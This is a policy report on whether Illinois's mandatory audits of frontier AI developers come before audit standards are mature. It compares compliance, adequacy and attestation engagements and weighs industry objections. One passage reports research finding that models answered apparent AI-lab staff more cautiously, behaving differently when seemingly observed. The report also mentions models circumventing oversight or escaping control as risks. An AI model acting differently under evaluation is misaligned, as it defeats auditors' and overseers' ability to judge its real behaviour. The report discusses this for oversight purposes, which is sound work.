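# Whether mandatory audits of frontier AI developers are premature before audit standards mature

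## What a frontier AI audit is and what it would mean for standards to be mature

A frontier AI audit is an outside party's examination of how a company that builds the most capable artificial intelligence models manages the dangers those models pose. The term and much of the practice's vocabulary come from finance, where independent accountants check companies' books. Auditing AI developers is much newer, and so far only one American state has mandated it. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the Act generally tracks earlier frontier AI laws in California and New York, but neither of those states requires an audit. California's bill once included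 independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed them to address opponents' concerns, according to a 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

The Illinois auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but opponents of the bill said that AI safety has no such standards. At a committee hearing on May 20, Ninia Linero of TechNet, a technology trade association, said the state would be asking private firms for "highly subjective determinations" without established national standards or certifications. A week earlier, the Senate Republican leader, John Curran, had complained that he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from serving as the auditor. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported both remarks and said that legislators had amended the bill between them to clarify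 who may audit and what the audit should include.

Curran and Linero had different complaints. The legislature took a week to write a rule on who may audit, but no legislature can that quickly produce an agreed way of judging whether a developer's precautions work. People debating whether audit mandates are premature often conflate such complaints, so the terms need to be distinguished first.

### Frontier developers and their frameworks

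Illinois defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who trains such a model or starts to. Only "large" frontier developers must be audited, meaning those whose revenues, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. OpenAI and Anthropic clearly qualify.

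Much of the audit covers the developer's frontier AI framework, a published account of how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Illinois counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The risk must also come from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

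The statute lists ten topics that a framework must cover. The developer must describe the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the mitigations that follow, and how it reviews both before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. It must also describe how it secures the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) against theft, responds to incidents, and governs the process internally. Finally, it must explain how it uses outside assessors, how it draws on national and international standards, when it updates the framework, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

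The Illinois General Assembly specified the topics a developer's framework must cover but lets each developer decide what to say about them. For example, a developer has to describe how it defines its danger thresholds, but the Act doesn't set any. Once the framework is public, the developer must comply with what it wrote, and a breach can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

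### What any audit needs

Any audit needs a subject, criteria, evidence, an independent auditor and a stated conclusion. In a financial audit, the subject is the company's annual accounts and the criteria are the accounting rules. The evidence includes invoices, bank confirmations and stock counts. The auditor is an accountant with no stake in the company, who signs an opinion on whether the accounts follow the rules. The accountant needs the rules to offer more than a personal view, and the evidence to do more than repeat what management said.

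*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies this pattern to AI. It defines an auditor as someone who verifies a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. The access matters because developers have legitimate reasons to keep many of the relevant details confidential, and outsiders have little reason to trust a company's assessment of itself. An auditor who reads only what the company has published can add little.

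### Compliance audits, adequacy audits and model evaluations

People use the word "audit" for at least three kinds of work. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that, before every release, staff will test whether the new model can help someone make a biological weapon, and that a named executive will approve the result.

- In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether staff ran the test before the release date and whether the executive signed.
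- In an adequacy audit, the auditor judges whether that test would catch a dangerous model, and whether the safeguards would hold against someone determined to misuse it.
- In a model evaluation, a tester puts the biology questions to the model and scores the answers.

The Illinois Act requires a compliance audit. A developer could pass it with a weak biology test, as long as that was the test it had committed to in its framework and staff ran it. It could also fall short on procedure despite having excellent safeguards, for example by publishing a change to its framework after the 30 days the Act allows.

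An early version of California's bill to regulate auditors drew a similar distinction between compliance and adequacy. As the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described it, that version would have had a state commission write "minimum compliance standards" for whether a system meets California law, and separate "advanced safety standards" for whether it goes substantially beyond that. The second category doesn't match adequacy exactly, since a system can exceed the legal minimum and still not be safe enough for the risks it poses.

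Model evaluations are the easiest of the three to mistake for audits, and everyday usage encourages the mistake. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (October 2026) introduces AI evaluators as professionals who audit systems. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) groups assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying under "third-party assessment" and treats them as closely related. An auditor may well use evaluation results as evidence, but Brundage and colleagues argue that rigorous tests of a model cannot settle every safety claim on their own. They say that risk comes from the way software, computing hardware and company governance interact, and that a model can do harm without being released. A perfect score on a biology test does not show whether a thief could copy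 the model's weights, or whether managers overruled staff who wanted to delay a release.

### The layers of a mature standard

The term "audit standards" covers three kinds of rules, all of which exist in financial auditing. Accounting principles define correct accounts, auditing standards specify how to plan the work and how much evidence to collect, and licensing and independence rules determine who may sign the audit. A frontier AI audit likewise needs criteria to audit against, methods for gathering and weighing evidence, and rules on who may audit.

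Criteria are mature when two competent auditors given the same evidence would usually reach the same verdict. Parts of the Illinois Act already meet that test, such as the 30-day deadline for publishing framework changes, which an auditor can check against a calendar. Other parts are far from meeting it. The framework has to describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and two auditors could easily disagree about which practices have consensus support. Criteria for adequacy audits are even less mature, because somebody must first decide how much protection is enough. In recommendations the governor released on November 18, an expert panel advising California proposed that the state, not the companies, make that decision by setting baseline standards for all AI developers, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety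 framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

Methods are mature when auditors know what evidence to ask for and how far to trust it. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko's September 2026 article in *Scientific American*, reports that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit, and the practitioners he interviewed disagree about basics. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Model behaviour is also difficult to use as evidence. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models identical tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The models adapted to the asker and tended to answer apparent employees of AI laboratories more cautiously. The effects were small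 on average, but they are a problem for auditors, who want to know how a model behaves with everyone else. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field does not really know how to solve this problem.

The amount and quality of evidence also limit how confident an auditor's conclusion can be. Accountants distinguish reasonable assurance, which is a high level of confidence, from limited assurance, which rests on less evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose a four-level scale for AI. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, while at the highest, the auditor can rule out material deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the lowest level.

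California has gone furthest in setting rules on auditors' competence and independence. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September. AB 1405 forbids anyone to sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering with the state, starting in 2029, though Newsom has since ordered agencies to bring some of the two laws' deadlines forward by about a year. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who held material responsibility for the matter at the audited company in the previous 12 months. SB 813 creates a voluntary tier of state-credentialed "independent verification organizations". Neither law requires developers to have an audit. Illinois does require one, but its law has only a few lines on the auditor's competence and independence.

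These layers may mature at different times. A registered and fully independent auditor may still have no reliable way to find out whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested, though an audit that only compares two dates needs little method. Anyone who calls the standards immature should therefore specify which layer is lacking and for which kind of audit.

### What "premature" can mean

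Some who call a mandate premature mean that nobody can perform the audit, because an auditor would have nothing to measure the developer against or no way to get the evidence. Brundage and colleagues consider the two highest steps on their scale not yet feasible technically or organisationally, but they recommend that developers start on the lowest step now. To make the same objection to a compliance audit, a critic would have to show that auditors cannot tell whether a developer followed its published framework.

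A milder complaint is that auditors can do the work but readers will learn little from their reports. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to satisfy a legal requirement. Critics call this checkbox compliance, because the company follows the rule without serving its purpose. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California Assemblymember behind the state's auditor laws, worries about companies that test their models for public show, although she thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Such an audit uses money and staff time but leaves the public no worse informed than before.

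Critics' most serious charge is that an early mandate does harm, through false assurance and lock-in. False assurance occurs when readers take more confidence from an auditor's signature than the evidence behind it supports. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, sees a precedent in bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. Lock-in occurs when early methods persist after better ones appear because law, contracts and training have grown up around them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma" for AI policy in general, in which acting too soon may entrench ineffective policies while waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks.

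These complaints are in tension. If nobody can perform an audit, no report will appear to mislead anyone, unless an auditor signs one anyway. A thin report becomes harmful when readers mistake it for a thorough one, so the risk depends largely on whether they know what the auditor did and did not examine. Settling each complaint would also take different evidence. A few pilot engagements could show whether auditors can do the work, while lock-in might take a decade to become visible.

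### The law in December 2026

No federal statute displaces the Illinois Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, with its audit duty following a year later. Tam notes in *United States*, an overview from late November, that several bills in Congress would require independent audits but none has become law. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new auditing duties on developers. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, proposed on November 19 to let more protective state laws survive. The White House accord with six technology companies calls for external audits, but it is a voluntary, nonbinding pledge, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. The main change in California since October is the set of November 18 recommendations,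 which include mandatory independent testing and verification. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

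## Audit, assessment, attestation and review in AI statutes

Whether an audit mandate is premature depends partly on how much confidence the auditor must provide. Lawmakers set that level, or leave it open, when they choose a word for the work. Accountants have defined some of these words precisely. An "examination", for example, requires far more evidence than a "review". An "assessment" could be as thorough as an examination or consist of a few interviews. Illinois chose "audit" and added a phrase from financial auditing that lawyers can read in at least three ways.

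### What accountants mean by each term

In an attestation engagement, a practitioner reports on something that is another party's responsibility. *AT Section 101*, a standard from the board that oversees audits of listed American companies (PCAOB), allows the report to cover either the subject itself or the other party's assertion about it. The subject need not be financial. An accountant could, for example, report on whether a developer's assertion that it tested every model before release is true. O'Reilly's *AT-C Preface* shows that the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) also include a section on "direct" examinations, in which the accountant measures the subject without first getting an assertion from the company.

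The AICPA defines three levels of service, which the US Government Accountability Office adopts for government work in its *Standards for Attestation Engagements and Reviews of Financial Statements*. In an examination, the most demanding level, the practitioner seeks reasonable assurance about how well the subject meets the criteria and issues an opinion, as O'Reilly's *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements* explains. A review gives only limited assurance. The practitioner mostly asks questions and looks for inconsistencies, then reports whether anything suggested a problem.

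In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the client and the practitioner settle in advance exactly what to check. Under the PCAOB's *AT Section 201*, the practitioner then reports the procedures and findings without giving an opinion. The report might record that 19 of 20 sampled releases had a signed approval, and readers would have to decide whether that was good enough.

"Assessment" and "evaluation" are not on the AICPA's list of services. A law that requires an assessment therefore doesn't specify how much evidence the assessor must gather or what form the conclusion must take, though some assessors do excellent work anyway.

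Agreed-upon procedures for AI developers are hard to call premature, since two parties could already agree to match release dates against test records. Examining whether a developer's safeguards are adequate is much more difficult, because it requires an accepted measure of adequacy.

### The Illinois audit clause

The audit duty is in section 10(d) of Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), the bill that became the Illinois Act. The clause is word for word the same in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on May 19, in the version the Senate sent to the House, and in the enacted text. TechNet's Ninia Linero objected to the lack of standards on May 20, so legislators had the complaint before them when they kept the wording. LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a record of the bill's progress, lists no House amendments, and the House passed the bill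 110 to 0 on May 27. John Curran, who had worried about his neighbour doing the audits, became a co-sponsor the same day.

The audit covers "compliance with the requirements of this Section," which means section 10, not the whole Act. Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the Act's obligations generally, as does Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) is closer to the text because it limits the audit to the section on frameworks. Besides the framework, that section covers the transparency reports developers publish when they release models, the summaries of internal-use risk they send to the state, and a ban on false statements. The duties to report safety incidents, register with the state and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor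 doesn't have to check them.

The ban on false statements could extend an audit well beyond record-keeping. Subsection (f) forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. An auditor who reads "the requirements of this Section" literally must assess whether the developer's public claims about danger were true, or at least made reasonably and in good faith, which the Act excuses. That is closer to an adequacy audit than anything else in the clause. A cautious auditor might only compare the claims with the company's own test results.

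The auditor must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any "material deviations", and include any recommendations for improvement. The Act doesn't define "substantially" or "material". Financial auditors treat an error as material if it could change the decisions of someone relying on the accounts, and they usually start from a dollar figure. A skipped safety test has no comparable figure. If a developer ran 39 of the 40 tests it promised but skipped the one for biological weapons, one auditor might call that substantial compliance and another might disagree.

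The auditor's threshold is also looser than the one for penalties. Under section 25 of the Illinois legislation, a developer that fails to comply with its own framework is liable for a civil penalty, and the severity of the failure affects only the amount. So a company could get a favourable audit report and still owe a penalty for a lapse the auditor considered minor.

The auditor must provide a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including how it designates and empowers the senior staff "responsible for such implementation". DLA Piper notes that the Act doesn't define internal controls, and that "such implementation" appears to mean implementation of the framework. Latham & Watkins expects auditors to ask whether the people in charge have the authority and resources to do the job. The firm suggests that developers prepare by appointing a chief AI safety officer, giving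 a board committee oversight of catastrophic risk and writing down how staff should escalate incidents. Assessing internal controls requires more judgement than the other tasks in the clause, but the legislators' word for it, "assessment", is the least defined.

The Act requires the auditor's report to describe the methodology used, but does not prescribe one in detail. The report must also describe the nature of the information reviewed, name the people involved and list their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it to certify the results. An informed reader could then tell a careful audit from a cursory one, unless the relevant passages are redacted. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material before publishing the report and sending it to the state. DLA Piper found no provision explicitly giving officials a right to the unredacted version. However, the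 Act exempts any unredacted report in the state's possession from public records requests, so the drafters evidently thought officials might hold one.

Auditors get "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The clause doesn't mention staff interviews or hands-on access to models, although an auditor could argue that "materials" includes the models. Developers may restrict note-taking and copying, which could make it harder for auditors to document the evidence behind their opinions, as they are required to do.

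The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore hire the experts as contractors. Latham & Watkins still expects few candidates to qualify at first, because accountants may not know AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

### How much assurance Illinois requires

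The Act never states a level of assurance, but the required contents of the report, together with what GAO and PCAOB have said about reviews, leave only an examination. Agreed-upon procedures produce no conclusion, so they could not establish whether a developer had substantially complied. A review does produce a conclusion, but GAO warns that practitioners doing reviews or agreed-upon procedures don't do enough work to develop findings or make recommendations. A PCAOB rule, since superseded, also said that practitioners should not accept a review of compliance with specified requirements.

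State law also contains evidence for a looser reading of "audit". The Illinois General Assembly's *Compliance audit* definition, which governs audits of public money, allows an examination, a review or agreed-upon procedures. SB 315 doesn't adopt that definition, and GAO's warning concerns government auditing, so a firm might try to sell a developer one of the cheaper engagements. The developer would then struggle to show that the engagement matched what section 10(d) describes.

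Illinois legislators could have specified in SB 315 which type of engagement they wanted. *HB 5391 Bill Analysis*, from ISACo, an association of Illinois counties, describes a bill that would have small local governments hire accountants for agreed-upon procedures and larger ones get a full audit. Similar wording in SB 315 would have settled how much assurance the state expects.

### What the first audit can examine

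Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the duties to have a framework and to have it audited both start on January 1, 2028. On that date, an auditor could check that the framework existed, covered the ten required topics and was on the company's website, but would not yet have a record under Illinois law of whether the developer had followed it.

The Act eases this problem because it requires a developer to "annually retain" an auditor, but section 10(d) sets no deadline for the report and no period that it must cover. An auditor hired in January could reasonably wait until autumn to test what staff had done since the start of the year. Accountants already issue two types of report on computing and payroll suppliers, one covering the design of controls on a given date and the other covering how they worked over several months. A first report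 that covered only the design of controls would be easy to produce but would give readers little information about conduct.

Some earlier conduct may be open to audit too. The subsections on transparency reports, quarterly risk summaries and false statements are part of "this Section" and have no start date of their own, so they appear to apply from January 1, 2027, when the Act takes effect. On that reading, the first auditor would have a year of transparency reports to check, although the parts that depend on a framework would be hard to judge for a period when Illinois did not require one. Developers will also have earlier frameworks, because California has required them since January 2026. An auditor could use those to learn how a company works, but a company's failure to follow its 2026 framework would not breach its 2028 duty.

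### Three readings of "generally accepted auditing standards"

SB 315 doesn't define "generally accepted auditing standards", and the most familiar meaning is the set of rules for auditing financial statements.

Illinois law gives critics good support for that meaning. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Financial audit* definition, auditors use the AICPA's generally accepted auditing standards to check whether financial statements are fairly presented. In the state's law on local government audits, a similar setting, the phrase means "auditing standards generally accepted in the United States". For compliance audits of public bodies, legislators instead named the AICPA's attestation standards. A critic can fairly argue that legislators who wrote "auditing standards" knew what the phrase meant and required auditors to follow rules made for financial statements.

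Defenders can answer that SB 315 requires a compliance audit, and that Illinois has had standards for such audits for decades. The AICPA's attestation standards apply to many subjects and include a section on compliance with laws and rules. Journal of Accountancy's *Clarified attestation standards issued* reports that the AICPA based its general, examination and review sections on ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on subjects other than historical financial information. The Illinois General Assembly's *Administrative Code* also supports a flexible reading. It requires state auditors to follow the current standards "applicable to the engagement", and lists generally accepted auditing standards as one set that may apply. SB 315 requires only that work be "consistent with" the standards, which is arguably looser than requiring work done under them. A court would also have reason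 to prefer a reading under which someone can perform the audit.

Third, the phrase may refer to whatever standards the profession accepts at the time of the audit, including standards not yet written. The AICPA designed its general attestation standard as a framework to which it adds rules for particular subjects, so it could add rules for AI safety. Defenders would welcome this reading because auditors could adopt better methods without a new statute. Critics could reply that it gives whoever publishes first a great deal of influence over what the law requires, since section 10 names no body to write or approve the standards. The state's emergency management agency can recommend changes to the Act in the report it must give legislators by January 1, 2029.

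A compliance audit is best read as an attestation, so the claim that no standards exist is too broad. An auditor in 2028 will have recognised rules for planning the work, weighing evidence and reporting a conclusion. But those rules don't cover how to determine whether a company's access logs are complete or whether it made a serious attempt at its safety test. They also depend on suitable criteria, which some of the vaguer promises in a developer's framework may not provide.

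PCAOB's text also poses a practical difficulty because it addresses certified public accountants in public practice. Illinois reserves some work for them, and under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0228*, anyone who signs a report expressing assurance on a financial statement is practising as a licensed accountant. But an SB 315 audit involves no financial statements, and section 10(d) does not require the auditor to be an accountant. A specialist AI safety firm could follow the attestation standards voluntarily without automatically coming under the accounting profession's licensing and discipline.

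### The terms other laws use

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which Illinois largely copied, require much less third-party involvement than the Illinois law does. According to Latham & Watkins, both require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how well their mitigations work. The firm calls this a self-described policy commitment. California's AB 1405 uses the term "covered AI audit" only to determine which auditors must register.

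The European Union's general-purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily, uses the term "evaluation". Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to having independent external evaluators test models that pose systemic risk. Signatories are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they looked early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The second exception addresses the objection that the profession isn't ready.

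| Law or code | Term | Object | Assurance implied | Who sets the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Audit of compliance | The duties in section 10, including the framework | Unstated, but the report's contents suggest reasonable assurance | The auditor, consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" |
| California SB 53 | Assessment by third parties, as the developer describes it | Catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of mitigations | None | The developer |
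| New York RAISE Act | Assessment by third parties, as the developer describes it | Catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of mitigations | None | The developer |
| California AB 1405 | Covered AI audit | AI audits that fall under the registration law | None fixed by the term | The auditor, subject to registration and independence rules |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent external model evaluation | Systemic risks from a model | None | The signatory and evaluator, within the Code's general requirements |

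The California and New York laws use weaker words than Illinois's SB 315, but they have outsiders consider whether mitigations are effective, which is a harder question than compliance. Both let developers decide how, or how far, outsiders examine it. SB 315 requires a signed report from an independent auditor, but the report mostly covers compliance. An objection that nobody can yet measure the adequacy of safeguards therefore counts more against a future law that required an independent auditor to report on adequacy than against SB 315.

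The required scope of an audit varies even within SB 315. Section 17 lets a developer comply with a federal regime instead, provided that the regime also requires independent audits covering the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting". The Illinois audit doesn't cover incident reporting, because that duty is in section 15. A federal audit that copied section 10(d) exactly might therefore not qualify as a substitute.

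### One promise under four engagements

Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to let anyone copy an unreleased model's weights off the company's servers without written approval from two named managers.

In an examination, the practitioner would ask for a list of every transfer during the year and first test whether it was complete. To do this, a security specialist might make a harmless copy and check whether the logs recorded it. The practitioner would then match transfers to approvals, question the managers, and look for accounts that could bypass the rule. If 3 transfers out of 400 had only one approval, the practitioner would have to decide whether the breaches were material. The report would give an opinion on whether the company had kept its promise in all material respects.

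A practitioner doing a review would ask the security team how the rule worked and compare the number of transfers with the number of approvals. If the totals differed, the practitioner would ask more questions. If an employee had deleted entries from both records, the totals would still match and the practitioner would probably miss it. The practitioner would report only that nothing had come to their attention to suggest a material breach. The superseded PCAOB rule suggests that a practitioner might also have to decline such a review.

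For agreed-upon procedures, the company and the practitioner might agree to check 25 transfers from the March log for two signatures each. The report would state that 24 had both signatures and one had only one. It would not cover the other eleven months, or whether the log was complete, unless the parties had added those checks.

A statute that requires only an "assessment" leaves open what the assessor must do. One assessor might read the security policy, talk to the head of security for an hour and call the arrangements strong. Another might ask whether requiring two managers' approvals would stop a thief who had stolen both their passwords, and spend a month trying to extract the model weights. The second assessor would learn more about the safety of the weights than an examiner who only matched signatures. To require such testing reliably, a legislature would have to specify it.

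## The case that audit mandates come too early

Most of the published case against the Illinois audit mandate comes from letters and testimony that trade associations sent to legislators and the governor in May and June 2026. The associations did not speak for every developer, since OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for SB 315 and Anthropic suggested some of the amendments, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. On June 2, the day one association asked Governor Pritzker for a veto, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would also require a yearly independent audit. Khan (2026) analyzes that blueprint clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security + Technology, a think tank.

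Google's view is harder to establish. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* lists Google as a partner of Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose founder, Adam Kovacevich, called the Illinois regime "all liability and no standards". Google may not agree with every letter the group sends.

### An impossible duty

NetChoice, a trade association for internet businesses, made the boldest argument. Bos (2026), in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, asked Pritzker on its behalf to veto the bill or at least strike the audit clause. Her reasoning has four steps:

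1. The Act requires audits consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices.
2. Nobody has written such standards for frontier model safety, and nobody certifies auditors to apply them.
3. A company cannot follow standards, or hire auditors, that do not exist.
4. A company that fails to get the audit risks a penalty of up to $3 million.

The Act would therefore punish companies for failing to do the impossible. Bos said this was worse than a market needing time to develop, because the bill provides no way for the standards or the auditors to emerge.

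Bos is right that frontier model safety has no auditing standard of its own. But her conclusion that the audits are impossible depends on reading the Act as requiring such a standard, and accountants' attestation standards already cover compliance audits. She also treats "qualified" as if it meant "certified", although the Act requires demonstrated competence and no certificate.

The clause that the Illinois General Assembly passed also separates the developer's duty to retain an independent third party from the third party's duty to follow the standards. A developer that had hired a competent firm would therefore have a good answer if someone later faulted the firm's methods. Bos could reply that an audit done to no real standard is not the audit the Act requires, and a court might agree with her in an extreme case.

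She also conceded that qualified auditors "could eventually emerge". The claim of impossibility is therefore a forecast about January 2028, and what was missing in June 2026 is only partial evidence for it. The $3 million figure applies only to repeat violations. A first penalty is capped at $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that has to hire an auditor.

Her complaint about the missing pathway still holds, because the Act gives nobody the job of writing standards for these audits. If accountants, specialist firms and developers each wait for someone else to start, the first auditor will have to improvise its own standards.

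### Too few auditors

The Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2026) told the bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, that there was not yet "a sufficient market of qualified auditors" and that companies could break the law simply because they could not find an auditor. Jeremy Kudon, who directs a startup coalition called the American Innovators Network, said no company in the United States was accredited to audit frontier models (Beecher Local, *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern*, 2026).

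Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that backed the bill, answered that traditional auditors and specialist firms that only verify and evaluate AI already do the component work. He and Kudon could both be right, because firms may do each part of the job even if none has done all of it or holds a credential for it. The Act lets an auditor contract for the technical expertise, which makes it easier to combine the parts.

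Demand for audits is so small that a handful of competent firms could meet it. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, so Illinois may need only about five audits a year.

However, a small market threatens auditors' independence. An auditor whose only large client is one of five possible customers has a strong reason to keep that client happy. Khan notes that the usual remedies when companies pay their own auditors are rotation and independent selection, and rotation works only if another qualified firm is available. The shortage CTA describes therefore supports concerns about independence more than concerns about feasibility.

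Governments use private assessors when there is too much work for officials to do themselves, as in the federal programme that checks the security of cloud services. Khan suggests that, with so few developers, government assessors might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent than private ones, a conclusion the trade associations did not draw. She acknowledges that the government lacks the necessary model access, methods and staff. If she is right, it could be too early for a private audit profession but not for outside scrutiny.

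The associations also warned that the mandate would harm startups. Kudon said startups would spend scarce capital on lawyers, and Bos said compliance burdens would hurt them more than large incumbents. Most startups will never reach the Act's revenue threshold of $500 million, but Kudon said that is not much money in a fast-growing industry. A company that passes the threshold after January 2028 has 90 days to find an auditor, which is not long when there are so few. Khan similarly argues that the audits and pre-release tests in OpenAI's plan would add a cost for startups entering the frontier tier.

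### Study first

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) objected mainly to the timing of the audit mandate. In CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), its state policy director, Megan Stokes, listed four things Illinois should find out before mandating audits: whether credible auditors exist, what standards they would apply, how the state would ensure consistency and accountability, and whether it needs a licensing scheme. Until then, she wrote, audit requirements are premature. This is easier to defend than Bos's position because Stokes only has to show that nobody has checked whether audits are possible, not that they are impossible. But she describes the lack of an auditing profession in almost the same words as Bos, so the two letters should not count as independent evidence about the market.

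Stokes assumes, without saying so, that a study can answer the questions, though the quality of an auditor's work may be hard to judge before anyone has done an audit. She also assumes that the study must finish before the legislature acts. Virginia, which she held up as a model, gave its study less than seven months. Illinois had about 19 months between her letter and the start of the audit duty, enough for a study of that length and a year to act on the results. So her argument supports adding a study to SB 315 at least as well as it supports a veto.

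Her two model states also did something rather different from what she described. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) orders a legislative commission to evaluate a possible framework for "independent verification organizations", private bodies that would check AI models and applications against best practices for preventing injury and property damage. The commission must consider six matters:

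- the nature and size of the risks
- the availability of metrics for them
- existing standards for reducing them
- current methods of judging whether those measures work
- what other states do
- the cost

The study's report was due on November 1, 2026. The bill began as a licensing scheme for verifiers, according to VPAP's *SB384* (2026), and a Senate finance committee substitute replaced that scheme with the study in February. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that welcomed the law, presented it as the first state legislation to advance independent verification. Stokes saw the same law as a reason to hold back. The text gives some support to both views because it commits Virginia to nothing, but it does not mention mandatory audits.

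Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), the state's consumer protection department will run a pilot from July 2027 to June 2030 with no more than five verification organisations. Each applicant must say which risks it will cover, propose an acceptable level for each, and explain how it will measure them. The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028. A separate working group has until February 1, 2027 to report on a long list of AI questions, including the laws that create such organisations.

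| What CCIA wants settled first | Virginia's study | Connecticut's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Whether credible auditors exist | Not among the six listed matters | The state will learn from who applies |
| What standards they would apply | Covers existing standards and methods | Applicants propose their own, and the state sets minimums in an agreement with each |
| How to ensure consistency and accountability | Not among the six listed matters | Annual reports to the state, which can withdraw its approval |
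| Whether licensing is necessary | Considered only if the commission recommends a framework | Evaluators may consider whether to make the programme permanent and who should run it |

Connecticut will let verifiers start work with methods they have proposed and will judge the results afterwards, which is close to the opposite of waiting for agreed standards. But developers choose whether to take part, and CCIA could fairly say that this is the important difference from a mandate, since no company will face a penalty while the verifiers learn. Developers have a modest reason to volunteer because they may use a verification as evidence when a private party sues over an injury or property damage, though not against the state.

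Khan also worries that requirements will come before the foundations they need. She describes OpenAI's blueprint as a list of obligations that depend on things nobody has built, including evaluation methods and a body of certified assessors, and says the pool of qualified auditors "does not meaningfully exist today". Stokes treated missing foundations as a reason to veto a state law, but Khan emphasises the danger that Congress will displace state laws before the federal replacement can function.

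OpenAI's proposal would make government testing of new models mandatory only once the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has enough expertise and capacity. It attaches no such condition to yearly audits, although it says common standards should underpin them. At least one company that would pay for the audits therefore evidently thinks they can start sooner than government testing. Representative Daniel Didech took the developers' support as a sign that they were able and willing to work under the Illinois bill. Their support is decent evidence that they expect to find an auditor, but weak evidence of how thorough the audit will be.

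### Lock-in

The lock-in argument assumes that firms will carry out audits in 2028 with whatever methods they have. Those firms would then train staff in these methods, developers would arrange their records to suit, and later auditors would copy the early reports because a familiar approach is easier to defend than a new one. By the time researchers found a better way to test safeguards, everyone involved would have a reason to keep the old way.

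The speed of AI development makes this more worrying. Wisor told legislators that model capabilities double every four months. At that rate, capabilities would grow eightfold between annual audits, and an audit method could be out of date before a second firm had learned it.

Lock-in justifies waiting only if the mandate also makes audit methods harder to change than they would be otherwise. Auditors and their clients form habits under voluntary audits too. A statute clearly makes lock-in worse if it prescribes the method, because only legislators can then replace it. SB 315 prescribes none, so an auditor can adopt a better test in 2029 without an amendment, and readers should be able to see the change in the audit report's description of its methodology.

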